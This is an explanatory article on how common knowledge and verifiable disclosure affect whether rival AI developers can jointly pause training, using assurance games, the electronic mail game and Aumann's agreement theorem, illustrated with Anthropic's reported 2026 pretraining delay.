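# Common knowledge and verifiable disclosure of AI training and deployment

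## Why it matters who knows that a developer is training, releasing or pausing

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes announce that they are training a new model, that they will release one, or that they are holding one back. Competitors, regulators and governments decide what to do partly based on these announcements. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security and better alignment (roughly, a model that follows its users' intentions and human values) before proceeding. He called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American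 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A competitor reading this would want to know whether the delay is real. If it would slow down only if others did too, it would also want to know whether Anthropic expects it to follow. Such questions belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A disclosure is verifiable when it comes with evidence that lets the recipient determine whether it is true. An announcement can be common knowledge without being verifiable, and vice versa.

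### What outsiders can see

A training run is one continuous use of computing power to build or improve a model. Engineers often measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps processors carry out. The run sets the model's weights, the settings that make up its digital "brain" (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Pretraining comes first and gives the model its basic capabilities. It is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so a developer that holds back pretraining can still improve its existing models.

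Outsiders see very little of a training run. They may see a data centre, but not which job its processors are running. They also have no product to examine for some time. Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Employees can use the model to write code or run experiments, including experiments that help build its successor. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Because the model and the work both stay inside the company, outsiders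 cannot see how the model is used or whether the company is keeping to this limit.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively wider groups of users, with checks between the stages. This is the most visible of a developer's actions, because people outside the company get to use the model. They can date each stage that reaches them, but they can't tell how long the model had been ready or what happened in the checks. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to Anthropic, Amodei said in October 2026, months after the event, that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June.

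A developer pauses when it deliberately halts or postpones training, internal deployment or release. Pausing is the extreme case of pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could so that safety work keeps up. A pause is hard to observe because nothing happens. An outsider can notice that a training run has not started only if they know when it was due to start, and as the Tech Trenches writer points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

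The word "pause" also leaves open how much has stopped. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale internal research continued. Nolan described Anthropic's decision as a pause in the release of its next model, although the company had not yet begun to pretrain it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. A company could take any one of these steps without the others, so a rival that hears only that Anthropic has "paused" does not yet know which steps it would be matching.

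### Who uses the information

Rival developers have the most immediate use for knowing whether a developer is training, releasing or pausing. In September 2026, shortly after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to three unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). If the sources are right, news of one company's release can bring forward another's. A rival that learns of a pause may take the chance to slow down safely or use the weeks to get ahead. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

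Regulators need to know about training runs early. UA.News reports that Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, and that he would let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. An agency cannot ask for the assessment of a run it has not heard of. At present it would usually depend on the developer's goodwill because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most risk management in the industry is voluntary. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Knowing what developers are training would give policymakers longer to gather evidence, though it would not remove the dilemma.

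Other governments may see a pause as an offer to negotiate or as a chance to gain ground. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. That plan works only if Chinese officials see the pause and believe it. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so Chinese officials would need to notice the signal quickly.

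The public includes customers, employees, voters and, since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its shareholders. They can reward a cautious developer or desert a reckless one only if they know what it is doing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make the same point about safety in general in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), where they argue that consumers who cannot assess how risky a system is cannot adjust what they will pay for it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market's opening after the November announcement, according to Nolan, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the announcement. The Tech Trenches writer notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forces index funds to buy.

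### When pausing pays

In this example, two developers, A and B, must each pause or continue. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The figures are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the developer receiving it.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both developers pause, they keep their relative positions and build safer systems, so each gets 9. If both continue, they keep their positions but run more risk, so each gets 7. If only one pauses, it loses its place and gets 0. The other gains a lead but gets 8 rather than 9, because in this table the lead is worth slightly less to it than the safety of a joint pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports on a 2026 letter motivated by the fear of pausing alone, in which more than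 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down by itself.

Suppose A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*. If A pauses, it can expect 9*p*. If it continues, it can expect 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which comes to 7 + *p*. Pausing is the better choice when

9*p* > 7 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 7/8.

Pausing and continuing have the same expected value, 7.875, when a developer thinks the probability that its rival will pause is exactly 7/8. A developer that is 80% sure its rival will pause should still continue, because continuing has an expected value of 7.8 and pausing only 7.2. At 90%, pausing is better, with an expected value of 8.1 compared with 7.9 for continuing. The same calculation applies to B.

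Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it is confident enough that the other will. Both pausing and both continuing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither developer gains by changing course alone. Two developers with identical preferences can therefore end up at 9 each or at 7 each, depending only on what each believes about the other. Better information can move them from the worse outcome to the better one without changing what they want.

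The threshold is as high as 7/8 because a developer loses much more by mistakenly pausing than by mistakenly continuing. It gives up 7 points if it pauses while its rival continues, but only 1 if it continues while its rival pauses. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 7/(7 + 1).

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and each has a place in the table. Trust between developers corresponds to *p*. The other four correspond to the payoffs: the shared gain from cooperating (9), the exposure of a company that cooperates alone (0), the advantage of one that does not reciprocate (8), and the shared harm when nobody cooperates (7, which would be lower if the risks were worse). If a company that paused alone got 5 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 7/8 to 2/3. A short pause may therefore be easier to start,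 since it leaves a company that pauses alone less exposed. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competitive pressure.

The result changes if the developer that continues alone gets 10 instead of 8, because a lead is worth more to it than shared safety. If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 7 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better in both cases, so the probability *p* no longer matters. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pause does better by continuing. Both developers would still prefer 9 each to 7 each, but this is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single encounter no amount of information will lead them to pause.

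Something has to change the payoffs instead. If a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that continues, the 10 becomes 8 and the 7 becomes 5, which restores an assurance game with a threshold of 5/6. If the authorities catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be 8 to have the same effect on average. Repeated dealings can also help, since a developer that can see what its rival did this time can respond next time. Askell and colleagues caution that if AI progress is very rapid, development may be closer to a single encounter than to a repeated one.

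People disagree about whether developers are playing a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and the answer may differ between companies. Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues assume that the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may have none, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A sudden leap in capability, however, would make a lone lead extremely valuable. Askell and colleagues also define the underlying problem broadly enough to cover both games. An older definition covers only the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. Their definition requires only that each party believes not cooperating is in its interest, given what it expects the others to do. This is also true in an assurance game if the parties expect each other not to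 cooperate.

Developers' own statements do not settle whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi read Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as saying that the company would not pace the frontier alone and that most of the programme had to apply across the industry. A company in either game could take that position, because both games make a joint pause preferable to a joint race. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties. A yes would establish that he ranks a joint pause above a joint race (9 above 7). It would not establish what Anthropic would do if it knew that everyone else had stopped, which is where the two games differ.

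### Known, known to be known, and checkable

When the payoffs allow information to help, it matters whether the action is known, whether people know that others know about it, and whether anyone can check it. The November announcement shows that one of these can be true without the others.

Anthropic disclosed the delay before Amodei wrote about it. In the risk factors of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, dated 26 October, the company said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Any rival could have learned of the delay from that day, and the press reported it. But the risk factors ran to about 94 pages, according to NDTV, and Anthropic could not be sure which rivals had noticed. Amodei's essay five weeks later put the delay in the headlines, where each rival could assume that the others had seen it too.

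That assumption matters because a pause lasts only as long as the developer keeps choosing it. Suppose A has paused, and B has noticed and will therefore pause too. A, however, puts the chance that B has noticed at only 80%, and expects B to continue training otherwise. Since 80% is below the 7/8 threshold, A should resume training. The joint pause then fails because A is too unsure that B knows about its pause, even though B does know.

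A developer's claim to have paused needs checking, because the developer benefits from being believed whether or not the claim is true. A gets 9 if both developers pause and 0 if it pauses alone, while continuing gets it 8 if B pauses and 7 if B does not. A developer with no intention of stopping would therefore like its rival to think that it has stopped. The Tech Trenches writer accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that the company is the only source for both the planned date and the actual one. Amodei himself wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

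A bare announcement of a pause is weaker evidence the more often a developer that had not paused would make it. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to have paused or continued training, and is sure that A would announce a real pause. The announcement then raises B's confidence in the pause to at least 7/8 only if a developer that had continued training would make the same claim no more than one time in seven.

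## Common knowledge, and how it differs from everyone knowing

A joint pause can fail even when both developers know about it, because each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Lewis wanted to explain how people settle on conventions such as the meanings of words, which work only if everyone can count on everyone else to follow them. The economist Robert Aumann independently gave another definition in 1976.

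### Levels of knowledge

Take a group of developers and a fact, such as "A has paused". The fact is mutual knowledge if every developer in the group knows it. It is second-order mutual knowledge if everyone knows that everyone knows it. A third "everyone knows that" at the front makes it third-order, and so on. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write *E* for "everyone knows" and build the levels one at a time. If φ is the fact, then

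*E*¹φ = *E*φ, and *E*ᵏ⁺¹φ = *E*(*E*ᵏφ).

The fact φ is common knowledge if *E*ᵏφ is true for every *k*, with no highest level. Each level implies all the levels below it. Halpern and Moses also require that anything known is true, so nobody can have common knowledge of a pause that never happened. A false announcement can create at most common belief.

Nobody could check an infinite list of conditions one by one. Aumann's approach instead lists the possible states of the world and identifies which of them each developer can tell apart. Suppose A may pause and, if it does, sends B a message saying so, and B's computer confirms any message that arrives. The message or the confirmation may be lost, so there are four possible states.

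| State | A has paused | B has A's message | A has B's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |

A developer's partition groups together the states it cannot tell apart. Developer A knows whether it has paused and whether it has a confirmation, but without a confirmation it cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Its partition is {1}, {2, 3}, {4}. Developer B knows only whether a message has arrived, so its partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}. A developer knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the group that contains the actual state.

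Suppose both messages have arrived, so the true state is 1. B knows that A has paused, because A has paused in both state 1 and state 2. A knows that B knows, because it has the confirmation. But B cannot rule out state 2, where A has no confirmation. In state 2, A could not rule out state 3, where B has heard nothing. In state 3, B could not rule out state 4, where A has not paused. For Aumann, a fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state that such a chain can reach. This chain reaches state 4, so A's pause is not common knowledge, and the developers have only second-order mutual knowledge of it.

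If A had told B in person, states 2 and 3 would not exist. Both developers could distinguish "A has paused and said so" from "A has not paused", and no chain would connect the two states.

### What a public announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle shows that an announcement can matter even when it tells nobody a new fact. In a group of children, some have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other children's foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that her own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

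If only one child is muddy, she sees no mud on anyone else and answers yes to the first question. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, each sees mud on the other and answers no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. With *k* muddy children, it takes *k* questions.

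When two or more children are muddy, every child can see mud before the father speaks, but Halpern and Moses show that without his statement the children would answer no forever. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, Alice knows that someone is muddy because she can see Bob. But she doesn't know that Bob knows, because she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. With *k* muddy children, the fact that someone is muddy starts out as mutual knowledge of order *k* − 1, and the children need order *k*. The father's statement supplies the missing level and every level above it, because each child hears it and knows that all the others hear it. It would not have helped if he had told each child privately, without the others noticing.

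A regulator could be in the father's position if it has privately warned every developer about the same dangerous capability. Each developer would know about the danger but couldn't count on the others to know. Developers would learn nothing new about the danger from a public statement, but each would learn what the others know, and in an assurance game that can decide whether they pause.

The children in the puzzle trust their father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* note that a version with messy diners depends on the cook telling the truth, since otherwise his announcement would not generate common knowledge. When a company announces a pause, it becomes common knowledge, at most, that the company announced one, and the audience still has to decide whether to believe the company.

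People can also have common knowledge without hearing an announcement together. Halpern and Moses, following Clark and Marshall, say that belonging to a community can be enough. Licensed drivers all know what a red traffic light means and can rely on each other to know it. A well-publicised rule that applies to every AI developer could become common knowledge among them in the same way.

### Why confirmations may never lead to a pause

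When developers cannot meet, confirming each other's messages can fail completely to bring them close enough to common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989) showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game*, using a two-player game in which only one player learns which situation they are both in.

In a version with two AI developers, A and B, A runs tests that have a 50% chance of finding a danger. If there is a danger, the payoffs are those of the assurance game in which a developer should pause only if it is at least 7/8 sure that its rival will pause. If there is no danger, a developer that continues gets 2 points more than it would if there were one, so pausing has no advantage. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

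| | Danger, B pauses | Danger, B continues | No danger, B pauses | No danger, B continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **A continues** | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |

If A finds a danger, its computer automatically e-mails B's computer. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a 5% chance of going missing, and the exchange ends when one does. On average, 19 e-mails get through. Each developer then sees how many e-mails its own computer received and decides whether to pause.

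If A has found no danger, it continues, because continuing gives it 10 rather than 9 if B pauses, and 9 rather than 0 if B continues.

If B has received nothing, either there is no danger (probability 0.5) or there is a danger and the first e-mail went missing (probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025). B therefore puts the chance that there is no danger at 0.5/0.525, or about 95%. A continues when there is no danger, so B should continue too.

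Suppose A has found a danger and e-mailed B, but has received no confirmation. The chance that the e-mail went missing was 0.05, and the chance that it arrived but the confirmation went missing was 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A must therefore put the chance that B never received the e-mail at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or 51.3%. A developer that has received nothing continues, so the chance that B will pause is at most 48.7%. A will pause only if that chance is at least 87.5%, so it continues despite knowing about the danger.

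Suppose instead that B received and confirmed the first e-mail but heard nothing more. There is a 51.3% chance that B's confirmation was lost. A continues if it receives no confirmation, so B continues too.

The same reasoning applies however many e-mails arrive. Whichever developer is waiting for a reply thinks its last e-mail was probably lost. If it was, the other developer is one step earlier in the exchange, where continuing is already the better choice. Both developers therefore continue even after a thousand e-mails, when each knows about the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through hundreds of levels.

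Real people rarely follow such reasoning to its end, and economists often use this game to make that point. Two companies that had exchanged three confirmations would probably consider the matter settled. A's calculation after its first e-mail is harder to dismiss, because it takes only two steps. A company that asks for a reply and gets none has good reason to doubt that its message arrived.

The trouble also depends on each developer deciding after seeing its own e-mails. Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that players who could bind themselves in advance would do much better. Suppose A had committed to pausing if it found a danger, and B to pausing if it received at least one e-mail. When there was a danger, both would pause 95% of the time, so A's average payoff would be 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. B's would be 8.95, since it gets 8 when the first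 e-mail goes missing and A pauses alone. Both are well above the 7 that each gets when neither pauses. But without something to enforce the commitment, A would be tempted to break it whenever no confirmation came back.

### When messages can fail

Rubinstein's game is closely related to an older puzzle, the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* attributes to the computer scientist Jim Gray in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will.

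Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can lead to an attack. Suppose some plans could, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone under the plan, the other must attack whether or not he receives it. A plan with one fewer message would therefore have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. A plan with no messages cannot work either, because the second general would never hear of it.

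They then prove more generally that whenever the generals attack under a plan that guarantees coordination, the attack must be common knowledge between them. They also prove that where any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Some things do become common knowledge without messages. If everyone can see the same reliable clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Similarly, if two developers have common knowledge that a pause ends on 1 March, they need no further message to have common knowledge that the date has arrived.

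The coordinated attack result covers every possible messaging plan, but it assumes that the generals insist on certainty. Rubinstein's players would accept a 1 in 8 chance of pausing alone and still fail to coordinate, but only under a plan in which they send confirmations endlessly and with payoffs like those above.

Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge just as lost messages can. Morris and Shin describe a case, which they credit to Halpern and Moses, in which every message arrives, either instantly or after a short delay. Suppose the delay is one day, and the recipient cannot tell whether a message was delayed. One day after sending a message, A can be sure that B has it. B can't rule out that the message arrived instantly, so B has to wait a day after receiving it to be sure that A knows it has arrived. Since B may have received the message a day after A sent it, A can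 be sure that B knows this only two days after sending it. Each further level of knowledge takes another day, so the message never becomes common knowledge.

Putting the date on the message solves the problem if both sides trust the date and know that the delay is never longer than a day. A and B can then both work out when the day is up, and the message's arrival becomes common knowledge at that moment. An announcement of a pause is therefore more useful to rivals if it carries a reliable date.

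### Why full common knowledge is unnecessary

Few facts about the world become common knowledge in the strict sense. In 1989 the game theorists Monderer and Samet proposed a weaker standard, common *p*-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives two equivalent definitions. Under the first, a fact is common *p*-belief if each person considers it at least *p* likely, each also considers it at least *p* likely that all of them do, and so on without end.

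An equivalent definition is easier to use. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*. To show that a fact is common *p*-belief, it is enough to find one such event, without checking every level of beliefs about others' beliefs.

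Suppose a regulator broadcasts a warning whenever it finds a danger, and each of two developers independently sees the warning with probability 0.95. A developer that has seen the warning gives a probability of 0.95 to the event that both have seen it, because its rival had a 95% chance of seeing it too. That event is therefore 0.95-evident. Since the regulator sends the warning only when there is a danger, the danger is common 0.95-belief whenever both developers have seen the warning.

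This is above the 7/8 threshold, so a developer that expects its rival to pause on seeing the warning should do the same. Pausing has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, and continuing 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 7 = 7.95. When there is a danger, both developers pause about 90% of the time (0.95²), and only one pauses about 9.5% of the time. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The maximum failure rate depends on the payoffs, and is 12.5% in the developers' example.

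The broadcast works even with the 5% failure rate that makes the e-mail exchange fail, because nobody expects a reply to it. Morris and Shin show that a single e-mail without confirmations would also work. A would send it and be 95% sure that it had arrived. If A asks for a confirmation and none comes, its confidence falls to 48.7%. Extra confirmations add levels of knowledge, but when the exchange breaks off, one side is less confident than if it had never asked for one.

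Common *p*-belief makes a joint pause possible but does not guarantee one. If each developer expects the other to ignore the warning, both should continue, and that outcome is also stable. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) considers a game where each player has two choices and needs a certain level of confidence in the others to cooperate. Players can sustain cooperation in exactly the states where the right conditions for it are common *p*-belief, with *p* set at that level.

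The more developers there are, the more likely each must be to see the warning for a joint pause to be stable. Suppose a developer gets 0 from pausing unless all the others pause too. With three developers, one that has seen the warning puts the chance that both others have seen it at 0.95², or about 90%, which is still enough. With four, the chance that all the others have seen it is 0.95³, or about 86%, and the joint pause is no longer stable. Each developer would then need an almost 96% chance of seeing the warning.

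Raising the payoff for pausing alone would help even if communication stayed poor. Suppose a developer that pauses alone during a danger gets 6.5 instead of 0. The threshold falls from 7/8 to 1/3, which is below the 48.7% at which the e-mail exchange failed. A can now pause whenever it finds a danger, and B whenever it receives at least one e-mail. Morris and Shin report a more general result for thresholds below one half. If the players start from the same probabilities and there is a 99% chance of a danger, then the danger is common 1/3-belief at least 98% of the time, whatever system they use to communicate. Compensating a developer that stops first could therefore partly substitute for better disclosure, although the payoff for pausing alone would have to rise above 6 to bring the threshold below one half.

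Pausing is a yes-or-no choice in all these examples. Pacing is harder, because developers can slow down by any amount. Morris and Shin analyse a game in which two players choose from a continuous range and care about matching each other. In a version for AI, A and B each choose how many weeks to pause. Both want long pauses when the danger is high and short ones when it is low. A sees the danger exactly, while B relies on a report that is wrong 5% of the time.

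When the danger is high, A expects B to choose its "high" pause with probability 0.95 and its "low" pause with probability 0.05, and aims for the average. When the danger is low, the probabilities are reversed. The gap between A's two pauses is therefore 0.9 times the gap between B's, and by the same reasoning B's gap is 0.9 times A's. Both can be true only if the gaps are zero, so the two developers pause for the same number of weeks whatever they learn about the danger. This happens at any nonzero error rate, however small. It suggests that developers would find it easier to agree on a fixed pause, triggered by a clear event, than on a pause whose length each adjusts to its own estimate of the risk.

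### Five ways of disclosing a pause

A press release comes close to the broadcast. If A announces its pause to the world, any rival that reads the release can expect most others to have read it too. But A also needs its rivals to believe the announcement. A rival that thinks A's word is 80% reliable should still continue, because 80% is below 7/8, and A should expect it to do so. The rival would need better evidence that the pause was real, which a wider audience would not provide.

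With a confidential filing, A tells only a regulator about its pause, so the pause is not even mutual knowledge among developers. The filing can still help the regulator decide what to do. If the law requires such filings, rivals also know that the regulator knows A's plans, though they do not know what those plans are. For the filing to help developers pause together, the regulator would have to pass the information on, preferably to all of them at once.

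A private message between two laboratories can be enough, especially if neither waits for a confirmation. A telephone call is better, since each can hear that the other has understood. With three laboratories, if A tells B and C about the pause separately, both know about it but neither knows that the other has been told, just as when the father takes each child aside. A series of smaller meetings may not solve this, since *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result can still hold when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

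A leak that every rival has read is the clearest case of mutual knowledge without common knowledge. Rival B has read A's internal memo but cannot tell whether rival C has, and A may not know that anyone outside has seen it. If B would pause only alongside C, and thinks there is a 60% chance that C has read the memo, B should continue. A newspaper report about the leak could change B's mind even if the rivals learned nothing new about A from it.

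A public register would give developers one place to look, with a dated entry for each pause. It would bring them close to common knowledge only if they could count on each other to look. Anthropic's stock market filing was also open to everyone, but that alone was not enough. A register that automatically alerted every developer would do better. Like a press release, though, it could still contain false claims if nobody checked them.

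### Do people behave this way?

In 2014 the psychologist Kyle Thomas and his colleagues DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other shared knowledge. Participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner chose the same. Some learned about the payoffs privately, some from a messenger who also told them something about what their partner knew, and some from a loudspeaker announcement that both partners could hear. More participants tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other conditions. This fits the theory's central claim that adding a level or two of knowledge does not make something public.

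A 2004 experiment by the economists Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels gives less support to the theory's exact predictions. Participants chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid off only if enough others also chose it. In some sessions, everyone saw the same accurate figure for the risky option's value. In others, each participant received a private, slightly inaccurate estimate. Public information made people somewhat more willing to take the risk, but by less than the theory predicted.

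Private information therefore hindered coordination less than the theory predicts. The participants were individuals playing for modest sums, and an AI company with billions of dollars at stake might think much more carefully about what its rivals are likely to know. But if companies behave at all like these participants, a widely read leak could do more to bring about a joint pause than the definitions suggest.

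## What common knowledge of actions rules out

Different evidence could explain why one developer pauses and another continues, but this explanation is much harder to sustain if both decisions are common knowledge. Suppose each developer runs its own tests, and the one that paused may have found something alarming. The developer that continued should ask what its rival found, and the rival should ask why its pause didn't change the other's decision. Under certain assumptions, these questions end only when both developers are doing the same thing.

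### The agreement theorem

The argument goes back to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), in which Aumann defined common knowledge. He considered two people with the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before either has private information. Each then learns something and revises the prior into a posterior. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal, even if the two people learned quite different things.

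Suppose for contradiction that it is common knowledge that A puts the chance of danger at 30% and B puts it at 50%. Let *S* be the set of states that a chain of "cannot rule out" steps can reach from the true state. *S* consists of whole groups from A's partition, because a chain that reaches one state in a group can be extended to the rest. A's estimate must be 30% in each of those groups, or it would not be common knowledge, so the chance of danger across *S* is 30%. But *S* also consists of whole groups from B's partition, and B's estimate must be 50% in each of them, so the chance of danger across *S* is also 50%, which is a contradiction.

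Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place. He also pointed out that it fails if the two people merely know each other's posteriors.

Cave and Bacharach independently extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions in the 1980s (Samet 2010, *Agreeing to disagree*). Suppose A and B each pause exactly when they think danger is at least 40% likely, and it is common knowledge that A continues while B pauses. A continues in all of its groups in *S*, so the chance of danger is below 40% in each group and therefore across *S*. B pauses in all of its groups in *S*, so the chance of danger across *S* is at least 40%, which gives the same contradiction as before.

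Cave and Bacharach avoided the need for a numerical threshold by assuming that both people use the same rule to make decisions from their information, and that the rule obeys the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would make the same decision whichever of several things they learned should also make it without learning which. So if A would continue in every group that makes up *S*, and B would pause in every group that makes up *S*, then A would also continue and B would also pause if each knew only *S*. This is impossible, because the same rule applied to the same information gives the same decision.

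In a survey called *Common Knowledge*, the economist John Geanakoplos (1992) drew the broader conclusion that differences in private information are not needed to explain actions that are common knowledge, because some shared information would have led to the same actions. In this argument the shared information is *S*, although A and B may still know different things.

### Two developers and nine states

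*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how people with conflicting estimates can reach agreement just by announcing their estimates to each other. A nine-state example, recast for two AI developers who announce their decisions, illustrates the process.

Developers A and B plan similar training runs, and nine equally likely states cover everything either could find out about the risk. The runs are dangerous in states 3 and 4 and safe in the others. A's tests reveal only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. B's tests reveal only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each pauses if it thinks danger is at least 40% likely. Each also knows the other's rule and what the other's tests can detect, and neither gains or loses from what the other does.

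| True state | A's estimate of danger | A's first decision | B's estimate of danger | B's first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | Continue | 1/2 | Pause |
| 4 | 1/3 | Continue | 1/2 | Pause |
| 5 or 6 | 1/3 | Continue | 0 | Continue |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0 | Continue | 0 | Continue |

Suppose the true state is 1. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so it puts the chance of danger at 1/3 and decides to continue. B knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it puts the chance at 1/2 and decides to pause.

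Each already knows what the other has decided. A can work out that B is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, where B pauses. B knows that A will continue, because A's estimate never exceeds 1/3. But B does not know that A knows about B's pause, because B cannot rule out state 4, and in that state A could not rule out states 5 and 6, in which B continues. The divergence is therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, and it can last as long as neither says anything.

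They then take turns to announce their decisions in public.

1. A announces that it will continue. It would have done so in any state, so B learns nothing.
2. B announces that it will pause. Everyone now knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A knew this already, and its estimate stays at 1/3. If the state had been 4, however, A would have gone from {4, 5, 6} to being certain of danger.
3. A announces again that it will continue. B can now rule out state 4, because A would have switched to pausing. B's estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3.
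4. B announces that it will continue.

Nothing changes after that. It is common knowledge that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and both developers put the chance of danger at 1/3. B's announcement of a pause mattered because it made A's next announcement informative. A learned no new fact about the risk from it, much as the muddy children learn no new fact about the mud from their father's statement.

The two developers have agreed on the less cautious course. In state 1 this does no harm. In state 3 they would make the same announcements and both go ahead with a dangerous run, although B would have held back if they had never spoken. Sharing all their test results would not have prevented this, because the combined results cannot distinguish state 3 from states 1 and 2. The exchange leads both to pause only in state 4.

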